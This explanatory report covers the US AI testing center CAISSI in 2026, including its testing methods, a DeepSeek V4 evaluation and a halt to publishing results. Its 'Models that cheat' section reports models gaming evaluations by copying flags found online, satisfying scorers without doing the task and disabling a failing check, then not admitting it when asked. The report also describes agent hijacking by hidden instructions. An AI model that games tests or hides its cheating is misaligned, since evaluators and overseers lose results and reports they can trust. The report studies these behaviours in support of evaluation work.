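# The US AI safety center CAISSI in 2026: the halt to published model tests and the missing director

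## What the center is and what was reported in November 2026

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of the US Commerce Department that tests new AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The department created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and its name has changed twice since. Much of the interest in it comes from its work on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Companies give it access to their models under voluntary agreements.

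On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press published a story about the center by Garance Burke, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Burke reported that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had $10 million a year to spend, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

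The director's vacancy is the easiest of the reported claims to confirm. Burke reports that the center got a new director in April 2026 and lost him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. None of this depends on a confidential source. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the replacement, Chris Fall, had left the post.

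Burke's opening statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is right about something important, but it is too broad and Burke gave no source for it. Further down, Burke writes more narrowly that the center stopped issuing public reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, which Congress began asking about in August. That version fits earlier reporting. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a June Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order on AI into effect. President Trump had signed that order on 2 June, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its contents for members of Congress.

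The center kept publishing other documents, although the first sentence of the Associated Press story, read alone, suggests that it had gone silent. NIST lists a draft from the center that is open for public comment until February 2027. The center's page also has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Wall Street Journal's story.

Burke's account of the request to report to the White House relies on two former government officials with knowledge of the conversations, who wanted anonymity to spare current staff from repercussions. Former officials may know of such talks only through old colleagues, and the story cites no document or named official to support their account, though an informal arrangement may well leave no documents. In the headline, staff are "reporting to the White House", but the two officials described only a request to do so.

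Burke gave no source for the budget figure, though figures like this can be checked against public spending documents. She said it was about one-eighth of what the center's British counterpart receives, which would put the British budget at roughly $80 million.

The White House did not respond to Burke's specific questions about the center. Instead, it sent a statement saying that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the new reporting line, and it did not explain the missing test reports or the empty director's post. Little can be inferred from this, since press offices often avoid specific questions.

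Some critics told the Associated Press they feared that the reporting line would allow political influence over findings on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute those findings to please the technology industry. Others expected a center closer to the president to gain prominence and perhaps money. Burke called the center "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but this overstates its independence, because NIST belongs to the department and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary who runs it. The center has always been part of the executive branch, so the worry is about how much distance its testers keep from political staff in practice.

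### Three names in three years

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute the following month, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the institute remained in place.

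On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had for too long passed "under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported. In the same announcement, he promised that the center would keep commercial AI systems secure to "our national security standards". The department's new list of tasks for the center focused on national security, with tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and studies of AI systems from rival countries.

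Less of this was new than the change of name suggests. In November 2024, under President Biden, NIST (2024) had already described the institute as leading the TRAINS Taskforce, a government group on the national security risks of AI. FedScoop judged that the renamed body's primary role looked more or less the same. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

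The emphasis did move, though. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas:

- supporting the spread of AI through the US economy
- shaping conditions abroad in favor of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting it from adversaries

The first two items on that list are closer to promotion than to testing, so the center has reason both to want American models to succeed and to look for their faults.

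The center's present name comes from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces it to July 2025, when Trump said that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". In December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he opened an online poll on alternatives, and three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the choice was "Super Intelligence" (SI). Executive Order 14434 of 29 September commits the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law permits, and not to acknowledge the older term. The center then became CAISSI.

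The term is confusing to anyone who knows the field, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, and nothing in the order is limited to such systems. According to the section NIST quotes, "Super Intelligence" covers the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)). That definition includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have given it. An ordinary program that scores loan applications would seem to qualify.

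The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, interprets the order as changing federal terminology but not the reach of existing law. Statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until Congress or an agency amends them. The substance could still change, because Trump also told his science adviser to propose a legal definition of the new term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the adviser had 60 days, a period that ended on 28 November. The proposal would not bind anyone until Congress passed it.

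Meanwhile, federal websites use both the old and new terms. NIST's *Super intelligence* page has a notice that the agency is still updating its communications, and some of the center's documents from the summer of 2026 still have CAISI in their titles. Anyone searching for the center's work has to try all three names.

### The official mission

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. It then assigns the center six tasks:

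- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards
- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security
- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
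- to look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control)
- to coordinate with other agencies, among them the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, on methods and tests
- to represent American interests abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

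This list of duties is nearly word for word the one that MeriTalk printed in June 2025, except that "SI" has replaced "AI" throughout. The only other notable difference is that the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on standards, while the current one refers to NIST organizations and staff in general.

The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In practice, that means testing whether a model can do a specific harmful thing or help a person do it. This leaves out many of the harms that people associate with AI, such as biased decisions or lost jobs, because they are not national security questions in this sense.

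The center leads the "unclassified" tests, those that do not depend on secret information, and works with the defense and intelligence agencies, which can handle the rest. Secrecy law does not by itself keep unclassified results from the public, though there may be other grounds for withholding them, such as a developer's trade secrets or the risk of teaching an attacker something useful. But none of the center's six tasks requires it to publish. It can lead evaluations, give the results to other agencies and publish nothing, and still fulfill all six. This is one reason why an instruction from the White House could stop the reports without anyone having to change the center's mission.

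### No power to block a release

The center is not a regulator and cannot license a model, fine a company or delay a launch. At an awards ceremony in May 2025, a week before the first renaming, Lutnick said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which cites Deadline. He wanted a place where someone could find out whether a model had been checked.

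The executive order of June 2026 did not change this. It created a category of "covered frontier models" and aimed to widen the government's national security oversight of them, but the Congressional Research Service describes that oversight as voluntary, without formal licensing or required preclearance. A company can therefore decline a test, or take part, learn that its model gives real help to an attacker, and release it anyway. The center has no law it could use in such a case, though another part of government might.

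Burke compared the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. The center runs comparable tests on AI models, but it can only recommend standards, and it has shared less of its data since June 2026. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. When Burke's story was published, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

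That leaves the center with three softer kinds of influence: warning developers, informing other agencies, and publishing. It can tell a developer about a problem before release, and the developer may fix it to avoid embarrassment. NIST also lists an agreement under which the center helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI that federal offices might buy. People outside the government and the companies can see only what the center publishes, so an instruction to stop publishing matters more here than it would at an agency that could order a recall.

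### Model assessments and guidance

The center's publications include two kinds of document that the Associated Press story ran together under the word "research".

A model assessment reports test results for a named model. For example, the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The center can assess such a model without its developer's help, but it needs the developer to provide access to an unreleased American model. The center can also test a model without publishing the results, so a halt to publication does not by itself mean that testing has stopped.

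Guidance recommends how to do something and does not give test results for a named model. One example is a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which a computer gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026 and described the practices as voluntary. The draft open until February 2027 is also guidance, on "uplift", the extra ability a person gains at a task by using an AI model. Under its new name, the center also issued guidance on how to prepare for and respond to incidents while training and evaluating models.

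A hospital or bank deciding whether to run DeepSeek V4 can learn something from an assessment of it, but guidance on benchmarks will help only if the institution has the staff and computing power to run its own tests. Hardly anyone outside the developer has the access needed to test an unreleased model. Assessments also carry more political risk, because they can embarrass a company or a government that has praised it, while a document on good testing practice names no one. A count of the center's publications that combined assessments with guidance could make the year look busy even if the center had published none of its results on American frontier models.

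## How the center tests an AI model

The center has no legal power to demand an unreleased model, so it must first reach an agreement with the developer. The developer then provides access, often to a version with weaker safeguards than the public will get. The center's staff give the model tasks, score its answers and interpret the scores, then share the results with the developer and other parts of the government. The April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates the technical steps well because the center published its scores, costs and method. The center needed no agreement for that evaluation because V4 is an open-weight model.

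### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the center in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Both were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. The institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two sides would study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

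On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the maker of the Grok models. They cover tests before a model's release (pre-deployment evaluations), tests after release, and research. The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center had renegotiated these partnerships to match Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, the White House's policy program of July 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

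NIST gave more of the terms in its March 2026 presentation. A developer grants the center privileged access and waives its terms of service so that testers may try to "jailbreak" the model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The two sides share evaluation results confidentially to improve the developer's safeguards and the center's methods. A company can therefore hand over an unreleased model without much fear that its faults will become public.

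The agreements leave much to the companies' discretion. NIST's announcements set no deadline for handing over a model, do not define a "major" one and mention no penalty for a developer that withholds one. They also don't commit the center to test every model it is offered. Fixes are voluntary too, but NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of security fixes they made after tests by the center and its British partner.

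The center also gets access to private benchmarks through research agreements with outside testers, including METR, which evaluates AI agents; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the data company Scale AI. Private benchmarks are valuable because a developer is unlikely to have trained its model on them, but may well have trained it on questions that have been online for a year.

### Access to the model

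Developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. A publicly sold chatbot will usually refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a tester can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have given a useful answer. Its underlying ability matters because people often find ways around safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could remove them. Testing without safeguards comes closer to showing the most a determined attacker could get from the model. But it overstates what an ordinary customer could get, so a government also has to test the model with safeguards to learn how much they help.

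Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings. (The June executive order set up a separate classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) discusses.)

### The tasks each team sets

In many of the tests, the model works as an agent. Software gives it tools, such as a command line. The model takes a step, reads the result and takes another, until it submits an answer or uses up its budget.

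The cyber team tests whether a model can find weaknesses in software, write exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness) and automate attacks, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Many of the center's cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which come from competitions for human hackers. The player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system, or search through files, to find a secret string called the flag. In another benchmark, CVE-Bench, the model must write an exploit for a publicly known vulnerability. The exploit must cause a particular effect on a test server, such as creating a file, which a scoring program repeatedly checks for.

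The chemical and biological team measures how well models can predict the properties of biological molecules and design new ones. It also builds benchmarks to track progress in specialized chemical and biological models. NIST's description of the team includes no sample task, and a question that tests for weapons knowledge could be hazardous to publish. In October 2026, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through its partnership with the center. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

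The agent security team studies attacks on AI systems themselves. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. According to NIST's March presentation, the center tests for this in a replica it built of Google's office software, which language models filled with thousands of realistic files. The center also built an automated attacker that tries many attacks, keeps the more successful ones, and varies them for the next round. The center then measures how much of this each model withstands. Testing with a fixed list of known attacks tends to make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt. NIST reported that Chinese models were more vulnerable to hijacking than the leading models it compared them with.

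The frontier assessment team measures general ability in American and foreign models and works with developers on pre-release tests. Its projects include ways to score partial progress on hard tasks, which would help distinguish between two models that both fail. A typical task of this kind comes from PortBench, a private benchmark that the center built. The model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language.

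There is also an applied systems team, which studies people using AI in real work, including whether it makes them more productive.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026

The center ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips with its developer's recommended settings. It first repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, the science quiz GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. It then compared the model with three American models on nine benchmarks. The scores below, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), are percentages of tasks solved, with every model set to very high reasoning effort.

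| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real bugs in open-source software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and PhD-level science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
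| GPQA-Diamond | difficult science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

DeepSeek V4's results were very uneven. In mathematics it beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests and came within three points of GPT-5.5, but those tests have become so easy for leading models that the scores barely distinguish them. It solved fewer than half as many cyber challenges as GPT-5.5 and was more than 30 points behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. According to NIST, an earlier evaluation by the center, which included DeepSeek V3.1, also found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.

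None of the nine benchmarks directly tests whether the model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The science questions cover some relevant knowledge, but a high score on them shows only that the model is good at science.

The center also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 with that of American models. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small chunks of text by which developers bill), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 cost less on five of the seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini. The center left out PortBench because its scoring did not suit the cost method, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems in the GPT-5.4 mini run.

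The list prices alone would not have settled this:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input already in the cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges more than twice as much for new input but about a fifth as much for cached input, so the bill depends on how much of a task's input is cached. An agent that rereads its own long history at every step mostly uses cached input. The comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which a customer would also have to pay.

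### How the center arrived at eight months

The main finding was that DeepSeek V4 lagged the American frontier by about eight months. To estimate this gap, the center first turned each model's results into a single number for ability, using an approach inspired by Item Response Theory, a method for scoring exams. A student who passes hard questions is probably more able than one who passes only easy ones, and a question that only the best students pass is probably hard. The method estimates ability and difficulty together, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

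In the version the center used, model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half, and that chance approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. The center then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 got 1260, Opus 4.6 got 999, DeepSeek V4 got 800 and GPT-5.4 mini got 749. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, the estimated chance of success is about 75 percent for Opus 4.6 and about 93 percent for GPT-5.5.

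To convert the difference in points into months, the center plotted ability against release date for the leading American and Chinese models and fitted a trend line to each group. It used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, not only the nine in the table. DeepSeek V4 was close in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own technical report points to a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which tests to count. NIST says the center committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing the results to make the Chinese model look bad. It could still have favored the kinds of task American models do best when choosing them, and tracking competition with China is part of its job. The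 ARC-AGI-2 result is the most persuasive evidence for a longer lag, because an outside foundation wrote the test and kept the questions from the public. PortBench's questions are also secret, but the center wrote them and had not yet published a detailed description in May 2026.

The weakest part of the method is its use of a single number for ability, as if a model were equally strong in every subject. DeepSeek V4 isn't. Its eight-month lag is an average across skills, and the lag is probably longer in cyber work than in mathematics. The center gave its five subject areas equal weight, and other reasonable weights could change the result by months. The table also has only one benchmark for cyber, and DeepSeek V4's score on it is an estimate. The center used results from a subset of the tasks and filled in the rest with the same statistical model.

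The eight-month figure also compares only models that the public can use. American developers had stronger unreleased models, and the center had tested some of them.

### Models that cheat

In December 2025 the center published a study of its own records, which Hamin and Edelman summarized in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. The definition applies whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

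Sometimes the model finds the answer instead of working it out. GPT-5 searched the internet during capture-the-flag challenges, found a write-up posted after the original competition, and copied the flag. OpenAI's o3, asked to fix a bug in an open-source library, looked up the newer version that already had the fix. In one case the center had left a flag in a configuration file, and models found it.

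In other cases the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular vulnerability to make a server hang. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted that as a success. OpenAI's o4-mini switched off a failing check in a piece of software. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes these and other cases.

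Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. It appeared in 0.3 percent of the logs on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and in about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. On the center's version of CVE-Bench the share was 4.8 percent, enough to affect a comparison between models with close scores. Hamin and Edelman present all these figures as lower bounds.

These figures are lower bounds because the center's search could miss cheating. The center had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave them to several language models with a list of known tricks for each benchmark and, where available, the correct solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the center kept cases with an average of at least 5, according to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). People then checked every successful case in the results to guard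 against false accusations, but they would not have seen any trick that the models missed.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model the center checked for flag guessing on Cybench tried it, and none succeeded. The models in the study are now old. According to NIST's *Background* to the study, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had found that more capable models generally cheated more on tasks designed to be impossible. In July 2026 CyberScoop reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. The models did not reliably admit it when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check.

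The center advises other evaluators to review transcripts, close loopholes, state the rules in the task and agree on which tools a model may use for each benchmark. It also planned to adopt a corrected version of CVE-Bench. These measures help with known tricks, but evaluators will have to keep looking for new ones. The DeepSeek V4 report does not mention a search for cheating in that evaluation.

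### How much a benchmark score proves

Even an honestly obtained score can be misread, because its uncertainty depends on which questions it is meant to cover. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, or 90 percent. For those 200 questions, the score is uncertain only because the model might answer differently on another run. It is less certain as an estimate of how the model would do on all similar questions, because the 200 may happen to be easier or harder than the rest. The usual formula then gives a margin of about four percentage points either way.

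The center and another NIST laboratory set out this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). They call the first measure benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Evaluators often publish a score without saying which they mean. One model can score significantly higher than another on a fixed set of questions even when the evidence is too weak to say that it is better at such questions in general.

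In the DeepSeek V4 table, the one-point difference between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond is no reason to think that either is better at science, because the test has about 200 questions. The 39-point difference between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 on the cyber challenges is much less likely to be due to chance, unless the subset that DeepSeek V4 attempted was very small. The ranges for DeepSeek V4's overall ability score (800 ± 28) and GPT-5.4 mini's (749 ± 46) overlap.

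Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical techniques that other fields have long used. Like the exam method behind the eight-month figure, these techniques can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They need more assumptions than a simple average, but if those assumptions hold, they give narrower margins of error from the same data. The team tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It found that the difficulty labels question writers had given to GPQA-Diamond were a poor guide to how difficult the questions were for the models, according to NIST's *New Report*.

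The technique also shows differences that average scores hide. A group of models scored about 83 percent on each of two sets of tasks, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether a logical argument was valid. A model tended to get a given table problem right every time or wrong every time, but its answers to the logic problems were more likely to change between runs. A user could therefore catch some of the logic errors by asking again, while a repeated table problem would mostly produce the same mistake.

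The center's January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, is broader and less mathematical. It explains to technical staff how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, run it, and analyze and report the results. It reflects the center's experience of testing models with American developers, and NIST concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every goal of an evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on its researchers' work on AI agents to argue that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be good enough for drafting emails but unsuitable for paying invoices, and if it fails unpredictably, users cannot tell from its average score when it will fail.

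### Who receives the results, and how many there are

The center reports its findings directly to the developer, under the confidentiality terms of their agreement. Its frontier assessment team also writes reports, briefings and memos for government officials. The center chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose other members in March 2026 were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.

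The center had "completed" "more than 40" evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some on advanced models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. UPI (2026) also used the word "completed" in its report that day. The figure counts all completed evaluations, whether or not their results were published. NIST lists only a few assessments of named models among the center's news items, so most of the results had never appeared there even before the White House intervened in June.

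NIST also did not name the models or explain how the center counts evaluations. A model that the cyber and chemical teams both test before and after release could count as one evaluation or four. The figure therefore shows that the center was busy, but gives little indication of how many models it examined or how thoroughly.

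## The June 2026 order to stop publishing model assessments

In June 2026 the White House told the center to stop publishing its model assessments, according to unnamed sources. The center had published few of them before then. The instruction is separate from an executive order President Trump had signed a week earlier, which gave other agencies the lead in testing how well AI models can hack. The text of that order is public, and nothing in it concerns the center's publications.

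### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organizations, which were using it to find and patch flaws in their software. When the company proposed adding 70 more, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power for everyone.

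A model like this can help a software company find and fix a flaw, or help a criminal find the same flaw and break in. A fix works only after the people who run the software install it, and that can take a hospital or a small utility months. Defenders therefore gain a lot from having the model first, and much of the June executive order follows from this.

*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, attributes the order partly to the release of Mythos. The evidence that Mythos also led to the publication halt is weaker. Gizmodo, relaying The Wall Street Journal's story, wrote that the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Mythos, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Mythos is therefore a likely trigger, but Gizmodo quotes no official who gave it as the reason.

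Officials could not agree on who should test such models. Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, held two meetings with companies and trade groups about Mythos and similar models. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Then Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process "just like an FDA drug", and colleagues quickly played the idea down. The Commerce Department's candidate to do the testing was the center, and in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), an industry source described a tug-of-war between the department and the national security agencies over where testing should happen.

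### The announcement removed in May

During this dispute, the center's announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the web. NIST had posted it on 5 May. Six days later the link led to an error message, and it later redirected to the center's main site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A source told Axios that the center's staff were told to take the page down and were given no explanation. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to say on the record why the page was removed or whether the testing program was continuing.

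The removal of an announcement from the department's website is well established, but the account of the instruction to staff depends on one anonymous source. The removal was smaller than some later descriptions suggest. Reuters confirmed the loss of only that announcement, which contained no test results, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* refers to "a section" of the website.

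One possible motive is that the national security side wanted to stop the center from presenting itself as the government's tester. Another possibility is that the center spoke too soon, since Trump was about to visit Beijing and a White House official told Axios that any policy announcement would come directly from the president. Companies continued to give the government early access. Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available before release, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

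### What the June executive order set up

An earlier draft of the order would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, CyberScoop reported. According to the Brennan Center, Trump worried that the draft would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, also opposed it until officials cut the review to 30 days. Trump signed the new version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

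The order divides most of the work among the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA breaks codes and protects the military's networks, and CISA helps protect civilian systems.

| Who | Main duties under the order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | 2 July |
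| CISA | Issue directives to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools | 2 July |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA together | Build classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers | 1 August |
| NSA director | Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | none |
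| Commerce, through the director of NIST | Give advice on the classified tests and the framework | none |

The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess "advanced cyber capabilities" but not biological or chemical weapons, so the tests are narrower in scope than the center's own work. The three agencies must also use the tests to set a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. President Biden's 2023 order based its reporting rule on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer could calculate in advance. A threshold based on hacking ability is more closely tied to the danger, but a developer that does not know the tests cannot be sure whether its model will exceed the threshold.

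The framework allows a developer to ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners". That release may come well before the public gets the model, though several press accounts described the 30 days as a review before public release. The developer and the government can together choose which partners receive the model early to strengthen their defenses. The order sets no minimum for either the government's review or the partners' head start.

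All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order bars using its provisions to create a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that there was still "no opting-out of the NSA oversight", because the agency has to build its tests whether or not companies cooperate. That is right for models already on sale, which the NSA can buy, but the agency needs a developer's help to test an unreleased one. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) suggested that the review period, the trusted partners and the clearinghouse could become requirements in practice. A company that skipped the review and then had an embarrassing incident would be under pressure to explain its decision.

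The order does not name the center, but the center can contribute through the commerce secretary, whom the three agencies must consult through the director of NIST. The center's May 2026 agreements with developers already allowed for classified tests, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. There is a reasonable case for involving the NSA, which knows more than any civilian office about how foreign governments break into networks, but that does not mean it had to replace the center as the main tester.

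The Brennan Center doubted that the three lead agencies were ready. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The NSA had lost leaders in a political purge in 2025. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. The order also left open what would happen if the testers had not finished after 30 days, or if they and the developer disagreed about how serious a flaw was.

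### The publication halt

Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported the publication halt on 9 June. According to Gizmodo, the story named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal also described the executive order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the paper that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

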